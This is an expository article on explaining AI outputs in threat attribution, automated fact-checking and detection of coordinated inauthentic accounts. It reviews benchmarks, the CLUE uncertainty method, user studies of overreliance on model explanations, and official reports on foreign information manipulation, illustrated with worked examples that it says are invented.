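Results from other tests are hard to translate into an error rate for attributing an attack. In *CyberSOCEval* (2025), models correctly answered 43% to 53% of multiple-choice questions about threat reports, compared with 1.7% by chance, but real cases don't come with a list of possible answers. *AURA* (2025), which tests a system that names a likely group and country, also counts a case as solved if any of three attempts is right. A system that was right half the time, independently on each attempt, would score 87.5% on that measure, but an analyst given three different names wouldn't know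 which was right.

These tests give little reason to think that a model's rationale reveals its errors. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, o3-mini's descriptions of attackers scored 4.8 out of 5 for clarity, 3.7 for accuracy and 3.0 for sourcing, so a clear description could still be wrong. (The published scores for a specially trained GPT-4o are within 0.001 of o3-mini's on all six criteria, so the table may contain a mistake.) Models did better at explaining how an attack happened, where o3-mini scored 4.6 for accuracy.

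*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) rates models' explanations as fairly good, but only for attacks the models had detected correctly. An analyst can't tell from these ratings whether the explanation of a false detection would look any different. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) scores rationales by how closely their wording matches a reference answer, so a rationale could blame the wrong group and still score well if the rest of the wording matched.

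*Minerva* (2026) uses a more helpful check when training models for threat intelligence, screening out correct answers if the reasoning supports a different answer or uses no evidence from the question. This catches rationales that contradict themselves, but not consistent ones based on a misreading of the report. To catch those, the analyst has to go back to the source passage.

All these figures come from older models, so current models may make far fewer errors. Analysts still need to check the sources, because even a better model can't detect that two reports share an informant if neither mentions him.

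### Planted evidence

Paredes and colleagues note that attackers often plant false evidence, called a false flag, to mislead analysts. An intruder might copy Group X's code or leave comments in the language its members speak. If a model then attributes the attack to Group X because of the code and comments, an explanation that cites them is faithful to the model's reasoning, but the attribution is still wrong.

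Planted evidence lowers the likelihood ratio. Suppose Group X's code appears in 80% of its own attacks and in 20% of comparable attacks by others, who use it for ordinary reasons. The ratio is 4, so finding the code raises the probability that Group X is responsible from, say, 20% to 50%. If other attackers plant the code in a further 30% of their attacks, it appears in half of them. The ratio falls to 1.6, and finding the code raises the probability from 20% to only 29%. Nobody knows the rate of planting, because successful false flags aren't counted, so an exact probability that Group X is responsible would be misleading.

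Experts can't reliably spot a forgery by reading it. Van Gerwen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers generated fake threat intelligence and experts judged it to be as true as real intelligence. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* includes a test where models judge whether a trace is deliberately misleading, but a good enough copy of Group X's code may contain nothing that distinguishes it from the original.

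A tool can at least mark the evidence that the intruder could have planted and recompute the judgement without it. It would exclude code, comments and timestamps, but would usually keep payment records and data from a seized server. If the probability that Group X was responsible then falls from 80% to 30%, the analyst knows that the case against the group rests mostly on evidence that could have been planted.

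## Checking whether a claim is true

Fact-checkers can often check a claim without knowing who is behind it. A system that helps them usually selects a claim, splits it into parts, retrieves evidence on each part, judges whether the evidence supports or contradicts that part, gives a verdict and writes a justification. A mistake at any step can make the verdict wrong, so an explanation of the verdict alone won't show a fact-checker which step went wrong.

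Suppose this post is spreading: "Eastmere council shut 8 of its 20 polling stations this year to stop students voting, and turnout fell by half." The town and all the figures are invented.

### One claim from start to finish

The system selects the post because it contains figures that somebody can look up. It can explain this choice by highlighting "8 of its 20" and "fell by half". It then searches for an existing fact-check of the same claim and finds none. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) lists this kind of search among the five main tasks of automated fact-checking.

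Next, it splits the post into three parts and searches for evidence on each:

| Part | Evidence found | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The council shut 8 of its 20 polling stations | Official notices list 20 stations last year and 12 this year | Supported |
| It did so to stop students voting | None: the council met in private and hasn't published the minutes | Not enough evidence |
| Turnout fell by half | Official results give 62% last year and 55% this year | Refuted |

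Many readers will also infer that the closures caused the fall in turnout. That claim isn't in the post or in the system's list of parts, but a fact-checker who sees the list can add it.

Splitting a claim into parts doesn't always help. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 399 rumours from Twitter, split into 1,169 parts. Annotators marked the evidence sentences that bore on each part. Splitting significantly improved a language model's verdicts only when each part came with its own evidence. When the researchers repeated all the evidence after every part, the verdicts got no better and often got worse. Listing every document under every part is also a poor explanation, because the fact-checker still has to find the sentence that matters.

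The council's motive is the hardest part to judge. A system might label the accusation false because nothing supports it, but the missing minutes could confirm it. Akhter and colleagues found, using judgements that were sometimes wrong, that declining to judge part of a claim harmed the final verdict less than confidently mislabelling it. "Not enough evidence" is a poor explanation by itself, since it could mean that the search failed, that the record is private or that no record exists. The system should report where it searched and which document would settle the question, so that the fact-checker can request the minutes or call a councillor.

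The verdict on the whole post is "refuted", because a claim that joins three statements is false if any of them is false. But a voter who reads only that verdict may conclude that all 20 stations are open and go to one that has closed. For a compound claim, a verdict on each part is more useful than an overall one.

Finally, the system writes the justification: "Official notices show 12 polling stations this year, down from 20. Turnout fell from 62% to 55%, or by about a ninth. We found no record of the council's reasons, and the council has not published the minutes." Each sentence should link to its source.

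A well-written justification doesn't show that the verdict is right. In the newest task of *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, a system writes a full fact-checking article with citations, using a verdict and evidence that the organisers provide. This tests whether the system can argue for a given verdict, and a system that passes may argue just as well for a wrong verdict.

A system can reach the right verdict without good evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports results on AVeriTeC, a collection of 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. With no evidence, GPT-4o chose the right verdict from four options 53% of the time. A system that gave the same model access to stored web articles was right 72% of the time.

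The 2025 AVeriTeC contest counted a verdict only if the system's evidence was good enough. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains that a language model split the reference evidence into single facts to measure how many a system had found. According to *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), the winning system scored 0.33 and the organisers' baseline scored 0.20. Under the previous year's scoring method, the baseline would have beaten the winner by 0.50 to 0.41, so the ranking depends on the scoring method. The contest allowed only open models, and current systems may do much better.

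Even a high score wouldn't show how a system handles a case like the unpublished minutes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) points out that AVeriTeC and similar benchmarks provide clean, complete evidence, and none tests systems on degraded evidence.

### Why style says little about truth

Some detectors judge a post by how it is written, without looking for evidence. Polzehl and colleagues say these methods assume that disinformation uses misleading language and a typical sentence structure. Such a detector might flag the Eastmere post and highlight "to stop students voting" as inflammatory.

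But if the author changed "by half" to "by a ninth", the statement about turnout would become true and the style would stay the same. The author could also keep the false figure and have a language model rewrite the post in the tone of a council press release. The highlighted words may faithfully explain the detector's score, but they contain no information about turnout in Eastmere.

A style detector can still help a newsroom choose which posts to check first if false posts in its queue tend to sound different from true ones. The newsroom would have to test this on posts from its queue and repeat the test as writers adapt. But citing a post's emotional language in a published verdict doesn't tell readers whether turnout halved.

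### Why systems rely on secondary sources

Automated systems mostly find secondary sources such as news articles, although fact-checkers prefer the original records. One reason is that search software often ranks documents by how closely they resemble the claim. An article headlined "Turnout halves in Eastmere" resembles a post making that claim far more than a spreadsheet of votes does. Another reason is that some original records aren't online.

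A claim-checking model can look accurate on old claims but fail on new ones, partly because of the data developers use. FEVER, the dataset that established the standard method of claim verification, takes its evidence from Wikipedia. Datasets of real claims often include fact-checkers' articles, which contain the claim, the evidence and the verdict in one place. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) calls this leaked evidence and shows that models trained on one large dataset relied on it. No such article exists for a new claim that nobody has checked. AVeriTeC reduces this leakage by using only evidence published before the claim.

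Fact-checkers have good reason to go back to the original record, since other sources may only be repeating the claim. If a local news site reported that turnout had halved, and its only source was the post, the system would count the article as support for the claim, much as an intelligence analyst might count one informant twice. Fact-checking systems are prone to this mistake because, as *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) notes, they assume that their evidence documents are factual. An explanation should therefore mark which documents are original records and show where the others got their information.

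### Explaining why the model is uncertain

Suppose the system has found both the official results and the local news article. The model rates the claim about turnout as probably false, but with less certainty because of the article. A confidence score would show the fact-checker this uncertainty but not the reason for it.

Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, developed a method called CLUE to explain the reasons. CLUE first measures the uncertainty. The model gives a probability to each of three labels ("supports", "refutes" and "neutral"), and CLUE calculates their entropy, a standard measure of how spread out probabilities are:

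$$u(X)=-\sum_i P(y_i\mid X)\log_2 P(y_i\mid X)$$

Here X is the claim with its evidence, and P(yᵢ | X) is the model's probability for label yᵢ. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. If the model gives 80% to "refutes", 20% to "supports" and nothing to "neutral", the entropy is

$$-(0.8\log_2 0.8+0.2\log_2 0.2)\approx 0.72$$

The entropy would be 0 if the model put everything on one label, and 1.58 if it gave all three the same probability.

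CLUE then finds the phrases behind the uncertainty. It uses the model's attention weights, which are numbers that control how much the model draws on one word when it processes another. Words in the claim and the evidence with strong links between them become pairs of phrases. A language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. For Eastmere, the three most important pairs might be:

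- "fell by half" in the post and "55%, down from 62%" in the official results, which disagree
- "fell by half" in the post and "turnout halves" in the news article, which agree
- "55%, down from 62%" in the official results and "turnout halves" in the news article, which disagree

Lastly, CLUE prompts the original model to describe how each of the top three pairs affects its certainty. The model might output that the official results make it more certain the claim is false, while the article makes it less certain. The fact-checker then knows to check where the article got its figure. A second version of CLUE also reduces the model's attention to words outside the three pairs while it generates the explanation.

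A verdict with low entropy can still be wrong. If the search had missed the official results and found only the news article and a copy of it, the model might give 98% to "supports" and 2% to "refutes". The entropy would fall to 0.14 bits, but the verdict would be wrong. The formula uses only the model's own probabilities, so a split of 80% and 20% gives 0.72 bits whether the right label has the 80% or the 20%.

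CLUE can't help with the council's motive either, because there is no evidence about it to agree or conflict. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers conflicting evidence but not insufficient evidence. CLUE also needs access to the model's internal numbers, so a newsroom can't use it to explain a commercial chatbot's uncertainty.

The researchers tested whether the explanations were faithful by inserting random adjectives and adverbs into the input and checking whether the explanations mentioned the words that changed the entropy most. When they simply asked a model to explain its uncertainty, the correlation between mentioning a word and the size of the change was between −0.13 and −0.03, so the model tended to mention the wrong words. The second version of CLUE raised the correlation to between 0.02 and 0.10, which is still very weak.

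Twelve lay raters also ranked three explanations for each claim, including one from each of CLUE's two versions. A CLUE explanation came first 73% of the time for helpfulness and 68% for overall quality. This is weaker support than it seems, because random ranking would have put a CLUE explanation first 67% of the time.

### When the explanation is wrong

A fact-checker can read the evidence or a model's account of it. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared the two using GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced. They assigned 80 crowdworkers to five conditions, 16 in each, and had each worker judge 20 claims as true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to be hard to verify.

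Participants were right 59% of the time with no help, 73% with ten passages from Wikipedia and 74% with the model's explanation. The explanation took them 1.0 minute per claim, compared with 2.5 for the passages. On these averages, the explanation looks like the better choice. The results look very different after separating the claims that the model got right from those it got wrong:

| Participants saw | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
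|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Model's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the model was wrong, participants judged claims less accurately with its explanation than with no help. Showing them the passages as well didn't significantly improve this, and checking each claim took 2.7 minutes. Showing arguments for both sides reduced overreliance, but participants did worse on the claims that the model would have got right. The model could argue convincingly for the false side, for example by stating that a baseball manager ranked third in career wins when he ranked fifth.

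GPT-3.5's explanations gave the right answer on 78% of the claims. If participants' accuracy in each column stayed the same, they would do better on average with explanations than with passages whenever a model was right more than about 70% of the time. With a model that was right 95% of the time, they would judge 84% of claims correctly using explanations and 78% using passages. This is a reasonable argument for using explanations from current models on routine claims.

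But a better model may make mistakes that are harder to spot. When participants overruled a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. In one case, the model labelled a claim about a burial false and then gave details that confirmed it. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will have this clue less often. A model may also be less accurate than its average on posts that people have worded to get past it.

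### Evidence one click away

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would check easily accessible evidence. The 208 participants were crowdworkers, not fact-checkers. Each saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict and a certainty score, and had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. They could open two short pieces of evidence in the same window.

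In addition to the verdict and score, one group got an explanation of the verdict, another got a CLUE explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third got only a sentence repeating the verdict and score. Four of the eight verdicts were right. The model's certainty was above 50% for two of the right verdicts and two of the wrong ones, and below 50% for the rest.

| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
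|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Said they used the evidence | 65% | 71% | 68% |
| Said they used the explanation | 59% | 61% | 34% |

Across all groups, participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The paper doesn't give an accuracy score, but if using a right verdict and declining a wrong one both count as correct, participants chose correctly 69% of the time, with the three groups ranging from 68% to 70%.

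In every group, evidence was the source participants most often said they used, although its lead over the uncertainty explanation was not significant. People who got a written explanation were less likely to open all the evidence, but they said they used evidence about as often as the others. The evidence quoted in the explanations may have been enough for them.

Relying on quotations is risky because the model selects them. The system rated the claim "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics" true, with 73% certainty. According to one piece of evidence, "not all tea bags" contain plastic. The verdict explanation left this out, while the uncertainty explanation included it but changed a figure in the same passage from 20% to 10%. A reader would have had to open the evidence to notice either problem.

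The uncertainty explanations also had faults, and some participants found them contradictory. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The evidence quoted this idea to reject it, but CLUE matched the quotation to the claim and reported that they agreed. Fact-checking articles nearly always quote the claims they reject, so this error could happen often.

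The certainty score influenced participants but didn't help them. They used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones, although both kinds were wrong half the time. The researchers told participants that the score showed how confident the system was in its verdict. They derived the score from entropy but don't say how. One verdict had a certainty of 29%, so the score can't simply be the probability of the most likely label, which is always at least 33% when there are three labels.

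Participants who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less. The paper gives contradictory results on whether they also followed its verdicts more often, with a correlation of 0.43 across all participants but negative correlations within each group. Average trust hardly differed between the groups, so at least one of these correlations is probably wrong.

The experiment can't show that access to evidence improved decisions, because every group had it. Its participants resisted wrong advice more often than people in Si and colleagues' experiment who saw both passages and an explanation. But its participants could choose "do more research" instead of committing to an answer, and had two short excerpts to read instead of ten paragraphs.

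The evidence was also unusually helpful. Several excerpts came from finished fact-checks, and one contained the words "the claim is fabricated". A person checking the Eastmere post on the day it appeared would not have evidence like this.

Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources to avoid biasing participants, and told them to assume that all the evidence was reasonably reliable. Many participants complained about the missing names, and some looked for other signs of credibility, such as statistics, which anyone can invent. Both excerpts about tea bags came from companies that sell plastic-free ones, which a fact-checker would want to know before quoting either of them.

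## Judging whether accounts act together

Forty accounts post within an hour that turnout in Eastmere has halved. A fact-checker can establish that it fell by only a ninth without learning why they all posted the claim. One operator might run all 40 accounts, a student union might have asked its members to post, or the accounts might belong to strangers who had all seen the same message. Each account may look ordinary by itself, so a monitor has to compare them.

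### From posts to clusters

Monitors usually collect posts, measure how similarly the accounts behave, draw a network that connects similar accounts, drop the weak connections and inspect the clusters that remain. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020), an early description of this method, advises starting with a conjecture about the suspicious behaviour. If the monitor suspects that the 40 accounts spread the same web links, she needs all the links they posted, because if two accounts post the same link, a random 1% sample of all posts has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including both posts.

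*Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) compares accounts by the posts they reshare, the links and hashtags they use, their wording, and whose posts they reshare within ten seconds. The usual reasoning is that authentic users act independently, so unusual similarity suggests coordination. The survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) also describes methods that first connect similar posts or hashtags, then look at the accounts behind them.

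Many methods count two actions as joint only if they fall within the same time window. *Setting the clock* (2026) points out that the choice of window determines whether similar behaviour counts as coordination or coincidence. If two accounts reshare a post at random moments over ten hours, they have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of doing so within ten seconds of each other. If both reshare it in the first ten minutes, as people who get notifications might, the chance is about 1 in 30.

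The threshold for keeping a link matters just as much. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) compares texts posted within a day of each other and keeps pairs with a similarity of at least 0.7. Its strictest version also drops accounts with few strong connections, to avoid flagging ordinary users. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) instead tries many combinations of thresholds and checks how densely the remaining accounts connect. An analyst should see whether a cluster holds together when the threshold changes slightly. If the 40 accounts form one cluster at 0.70 but split into six unrelated groups at 0.75, the cluster is a result of the chosen threshold.

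### How much overlap chance produces

Suppose two accounts each pick 20 links at random from the same 1,000. The probability that they have six or more in common is

$$P(X\ge 6)=\sum_{k=6}^{20}\frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{980}{20-k}}{\binom{1000}{20}}\approx 9.3\times 10^{-7}$$

Among 10,000 accounts, about 46 pairs would have six or more links in common by chance. The probability for any one pair is only about 9 in 10 million, which makes such a match look very suspicious on its own, but 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs.

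Real accounts overlap far more because they favour popular links. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 links are popular, and each account picks ten of its links from those 50 and ten from the other 950. The accounts still choose independently, but the number of innocent pairs rises steeply:

| | Pairs with six or more links in common | Pairs with eight or more |
|---|---|---|
| All links equally popular | 46 | 0.03 |
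| Half of each account's links are popular ones | About 199,000 | About 1,200 |

A threshold of eight would work almost perfectly in the first case and produce over a thousand false leads in the second.

One remedy is to give rare links more weight. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) multiply each account's use of an item by

$$\mathrm{idf}_j=\ln\left(1+\frac{N}{n_j}\right)$$

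where N is the number of accounts and n_j is the number that used item j. They then measure similarity as the cosine of the angle between two accounts' lists of weighted counts, which is 0 if the accounts share nothing and 1 if their lists are proportional. In the example, 2,000 accounts post each popular link and about 105 post each of the others, so the weights are 1.8 and 4.6. Six popular links in common give a similarity of 0.08, while six of the less popular ones give 0.52.

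Busy accounts can still look similar by chance. Silva and colleagues therefore estimate how similar two accounts would be if items landed on accounts at random, with each account as active and each item about as popular as in the real data. They draw B = 100,000 random similarities for each pair of activity levels and count how many, β, are at least as high as the real one. The pair's p-value is

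$$p=\frac{1+\beta}{1+B}$$

In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. Under 1% of the random similarities were as high for the less active pair, but more than 90% were for the busier pair, so the busier pair's similarity was not unusual.

A low p-value is a reason to investigate a pair of accounts but doesn't prove coordination. With 100,000 draws, the lowest possible value is about 1 in 100,000, and about 500 of every 50 million uncoordinated pairs would reach it. The method also ignores timing and shared interests, so two fans of the same band can get a very low value.

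The researchers' best-scoring version multiplies p-values across links, hashtags and reshared posts, and then across all of an account's partners. This makes accounts with many partners look suspicious. An account with 20 partners, each with an unremarkable p-value of 0.5, gets a score of about 1 in a million, so it ranks as more suspicious than an account with one partner and a p-value of 0.001. An analyst therefore needs to see the separate p-values and the number of partners as well as the final score.

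Silva and colleagues tested the method on nine sets of accounts that platforms had attributed to information operations, along with control accounts that posted on related topics. On average, it ranked a random operation account above a random control account about 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The figure was close to 100% for a Venezuelan operation but only 34% for an Iranian one. The ranking excluded about half of the operation accounts because they had too little usable activity.

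### What to show for a flagged cluster

The analyst needs the posts themselves, the time gaps between them and a comparison group. For the 40 Eastmere accounts, an invented summary might compare them with 40 equally active accounts that posted about the same election that week:

| | Flagged accounts | Comparison accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Links posted by at least 30 of the 40 | 14 | 1 |
| Typical time between the first and thirtieth post of such a link | 50 seconds | 6 hours |
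| Posts with identical wording | 62% | 4% |

This is strong evidence that the accounts act together, but a student union that sent its members a text to paste would produce much the same pattern. The analyst should look for a public call to take part, and check whether the accounts existed before the campaign and also post about other things. Fan groups might post in similar bursts whenever a song comes out. A chain of local newspapers might use software that publishes the same article on 40 accounts at once.

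The result can depend on the comparison group. Compared with random users, almost any campaign group looks coordinated. A better comparison for the suspected student campaign is another campaign whose members are known to be genuine. Silva and colleagues cite *Beyond Interaction Patterns* as evidence that suitable controls can change conclusions about coordination.

Accounts can also coordinate without deceiving anyone. In its fourth report on foreign information manipulation, the EU's diplomatic service describes coordinated inauthentic behaviour as an organised effort to mislead people with multiple fake or inauthentic accounts (EEAS, 2026). To apply that label to the Eastmere cluster, an analyst needs evidence that the accounts hide who runs them, such as stolen profile pictures or a payment from an undisclosed client.

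For *Piloting the Integration of AI‐Driven Detection Methods to Counter Disinformation*, Stampe and Grimme (2026) interviewed 14 experts, including people from armed forces, police and companies that monitor social media. The experts cared more about tracing an output to the original data than about abstract explainability. Several found AI summaries or automatic clusters too vague or hard to trace. One liked matching activity to the working hours of different countries. This can suggest where an operator works, but other people in that time zone may fit the pattern too, and an operator can schedule posts.

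### Graph models and bot scores

Some detectors use a graph neural network, which scores an account from its own features and those of the accounts connected to it. In each round of calculation, the network combines an account's numbers with its neighbours' numbers, so after two rounds the score can also depend on the neighbours' neighbours.

GNNExplainer, a method that Stanford researchers published in 2019, searches for a small part of the graph that is enough to produce nearly the same prediction. It gives links and features weights between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights to preserve the prediction with as few of them as possible. Formally, it looks for a subgraph G_S with features X_S that maximises

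$$H(Y)-H(Y\mid G=G_S,\,X=X_S)$$

where Y is the prediction and H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty that CLUE also uses. The first term is fixed once developers have trained the model, so the search comes down to making the model as certain as possible from the small subgraph alone. A successor called PGExplainer trains a second network to produce such explanations for many cases at once. Another, SubgraphX, searches for connected groups of accounts and scores them with Shapley values.

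These methods can show an analyst which links to open first. But suppose a model flags a local reporter, and the explanation highlights her links to four known fake accounts. The analyst opens the links and finds that all four are abusive replies to the reporter. The explanation is faithful to the model, but the reporter is the fake accounts' target. This can easily happen in real data. The EEAS reports that accounts in Spamouflage, a Chinese-aligned operation, spread material by replying to government bodies. A graph that treats replies as links would connect those bodies to the operation.

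The highlighted links may also be only one of many possible explanations. If the reporter has ten such links and any three are enough to keep her score high, 120 different sets of three explain the score equally well. An analyst who disproves the three highlighted links might wrongly conclude that the score has no other basis.

Bot scores measure how closely an account resembles accounts that people have labelled as automated. Feature attribution can show that round-the-clock posting raised the score, which the analyst can check. This doesn't prove automation, because a newsroom whose staff share an account also posts around the clock. Bots can have unrelated owners, so a high score isn't evidence that accounts act together. Coordinated accounts can also score low. For example, the EEAS reports that Storm-1516, a Russia-aligned operation, increasingly relies on paid influencers, whose accounts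 may look entirely human.

### Detectors of synthetic media

The EEAS counted 147 incidents involving AI in 2025, up from 41 the year before, so analysts might use detectors of synthetic media to help expose campaigns. A high score from a detector supports further examination of whether software generated or altered a file. It can't show who made the file, whether the accounts that posted it work together, or whether its message is false. A detector should flag an honest charity's AI-generated illustration but not the genuine ballot video with a false caption.

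If the detector's heat map highlights a politician's mouth, an analyst can compare the lip movements with the sound. But she can't conclude that someone altered the mouth, because the detector may have reacted to compression or a beauty filter. Some detectors try to mark altered areas, and their maps are more direct evidence but can be wrong. An expert from the Swiss armed forces told Stampe and Grimme that working out whether a post belongs to an event and whether AI generated it was "an absolute nightmare".

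Other traces can be much stronger. Investigators examined about a dozen apparently independent news sites and found image-generation prompts in the file names of several site icons, as well as AI error messages in the pages. The prompts show how someone made the icons. The evidence about who runs the sites is the ownership of a web domain they relied on, which the EEAS uses to link them to Chinese state media.

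### Content and social explanations

Members of the public rarely see a network of accounts, but they often know who made a claim. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explaining information about the speaker helps people judge a claim. Content explanations covered the claim's wording, such as emotional language. Social explanations covered the speaker's job, political party and record of accuracy, and the setting of the claim. The social explanations included nothing about shares or links between accounts, so the experiment can't show how people would use evidence about a cluster of accounts.

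GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The researchers assigned 213 US crowdworkers to five groups of 40 to 45, and each person judged eight claims about COVID-19 as true or false. Nobody saw a final verdict from the model.

| Explanation | Correct answers (standard deviation) | Difference from no explanation | Usefulness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% (18) | – | – |
| Content | 73% (13) | +15 points | 4.39 |
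| Social | 71% (19) | +13 points | 4.55 |
| Both, agreeing | 85% (5) | +27 points | 5.74 |
| Both, conflicting | 61% (9) | +3 points | 4.84 |

Participants judged significantly more claims correctly with a content or social explanation alone than with no explanation or with a conflicting pair of the two. Content and social explanations did not differ significantly. Participants judged the most claims correctly when the two explanations agreed. They found conflicting pairs more useful than single explanations, even though they judged fewer claims correctly with them.

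The differences in percentage points are a safer guide to the gains over no explanation than effect sizes calculated from the published standard deviations. Those effect sizes are about 1.0 standard deviation for content, 0.7 for social and 2.0 for an agreeing pair. The last would be an enormous effect, and a standard deviation of 5 points is surprisingly small when a single answer is worth 12.5 points.

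In a second experiment with 231 crowdworkers, participants saw the two explanations one after the other, for claims about either COVID-19 or politics. They were right 69% to 78% of the time when the explanations agreed and 22% to 35% when they conflicted. People without explanations were right 48% of the time on COVID-19 and 56% on politics. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so the conflicting explanations seem to have pushed people towards the wrong answer.

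Gong and colleagues also scored accuracy weighted by participants' confidence. Agreement between the explanations had a partial eta squared of 0.22 for COVID-19 and 0.62 for politics. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation that a factor accounts for, after setting aside what the other factors explain. For COVID-19, agreement made a difference of 51 points when the social explanation came first and 8 points when the content explanation did.

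Agreement between the two explanations is nevertheless a poor sign that the model is right. In the wider set of claims the researchers ran through GPT-4o, its verdict was right 44% of the time when the explanations agreed and 87% of the time when they conflicted. A newsroom that displayed explanations only when they agreed might be showing readers the model's least reliable verdicts.

### How official bodies document foreign manipulation

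The EEAS documents foreign information manipulation and interference, which it defines as intentional, coordinated manipulative behaviour by states or others. Most of it is legal, and the content doesn't have to be false. In 2025 the EEAS recorded 540 incidents involving about 10,500 websites and social media channels. Its analysts break each incident into pieces of content and the techniques behind them, then record these in STIX, a standard format for sharing threat intelligence, which lets another team examine each part separately.

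The EEAS attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China. The other 65% remain unattributed, although they showed signs of coordination with channels tied to one of the two countries. Its previous report introduced four categories of channel: official state channels, state-controlled outlets, channels with hidden links to a state, and channels that merely act in line with one. European Security lists the evidence for sorting them, which includes financial records, shared computer infrastructure and repeated copying of content.

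Most channels are in the weakest category, those that merely act in line with a state. The 2026 report gives their share of the roughly 3,000 most active channels as 86% in one place and 91% in another. A channel's appearance in the report doesn't mean that Russia or China runs it.

The report also maps these channels, linking two if they appeared in the same incident, and treats dense links as a sign of frequent coordination. But busy channels will share incidents by chance. If one channel appeared in 100 of the 540 incidents and another in 50, they would share about nine even if they were unrelated. The number of shared incidents would be much more informative alongside the number expected by chance.

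The map also depends on where the analysts looked. About 88% of the recorded content was on X, which the EEAS attributes partly to easier access to data there. It warns that its sample is selective and doesn't represent all foreign manipulation. The number of channels doesn't measure influence either, since most operations failed to attract genuine engagement. Storm-1516 was the only one the report credits with reaching real public debate.

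The EEAS and France's VIGINUM treat who is acting together and who is responsible as separate questions. Both use the term "information manipulation set" for behaviours, tools and resources that they presume come from the same actor, even if they don't know who that is. Analysts can add new incidents to a set for months before they name anyone.

Accounts that act together may work for several clients. The EEAS found one network of fake accounts on X that boosted posts from both Spamouflage and Operation Overload, a Russia-aligned operation that spreads fake videos. The accounts seemed to receive lists of posts to promote, which suggests that the network was for hire. An analyst could correctly conclude from a cluster analysis that these accounts act together, but would be wrong to infer that they have a single client.

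## Testing whether the explanation matches the model

Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by reading it, because an unfaithful one may sound just as sensible. Developers have to test explanations by experimenting on the model. The question of faithfulness came up quickly in a project at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

### SHAP and LIME at MIT Lincoln Laboratory

*More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for cyber analysts who test software. A neural network read Python files and predicted whether each contained machine learning, which helped analysts find code that might need extra testing. The network seems to have made mistakes. For example, it gave a score of 87.4% to a test file called "uses_np_no_ml.py", a name that suggests the file used the calculation library numpy but no machine learning.

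The researchers had to explain a network they hadn't built. They used both SHAP and LIME to highlight the words that supported or contradicted each prediction, hoping that two methods would be more robust than one. In some cases, SHAP marked words as strongly supporting the prediction and LIME marked the same words as strongly contradicting it. This confused the users, and the researchers suspect such contradictions also make people distrust the model.

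Some users also confused the explanation methods with the model. Even after the researchers explained the difference, analysts tended to expect SHAP and LIME to retrain the model and correct its errors. They also found it a burden to inspect the highlighted words file by file.

The highlighting prompted one good question: "should the model really be using words like def or print for its prediction?" Both words are common in all kinds of Python programs, so they do little to indicate machine learning.

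All of this comes from demonstrations to users and stakeholders. The team had not yet done a formal evaluation, and the paper doesn't report how often SHAP and LIME disagreed or which was closer to what the network did.

### How both explanations can be correct

SHAP and LIME can give a word opposite signs without any software error. Suppose a classifier gives a file these scores, depending on whether it mentions numpy and sklearn, a machine-learning library:

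| Words in the file | Neither | numpy only | sklearn only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The file to explain mentions both numpy and sklearn. Adding numpy first raises the score by 0.40, while adding it after sklearn lowers the score by 0.10. SHAP averages the two changes and gives numpy +0.15. If LIME counts only the versions closest to the original file, it gives numpy −0.10, because removing numpy alone raises the score from 0.80 to 0.90. If LIME counts all four versions equally, it also gives +0.15. The sign of LIME's result therefore depends on how it weights the versions, a setting that most users never see.

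Explanations can also differ because of the baseline, the values that replace missing features, or random sampling. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that leading explanation methods often disagree and that practitioners have no established way to resolve these disagreements.

Experts can't tell from their knowledge of the subject whether an explanation matches the model. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, showed a security expert eight lists of important features for a detector of malicious PDF files, each from a different explanation method. The expert offered to use only "the models" that ranked a feature about the position of images first and to discard the others, but all eight lists explained the same model. The expert was choosing the most plausible explanation, which may not have been the most faithful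 to the model.

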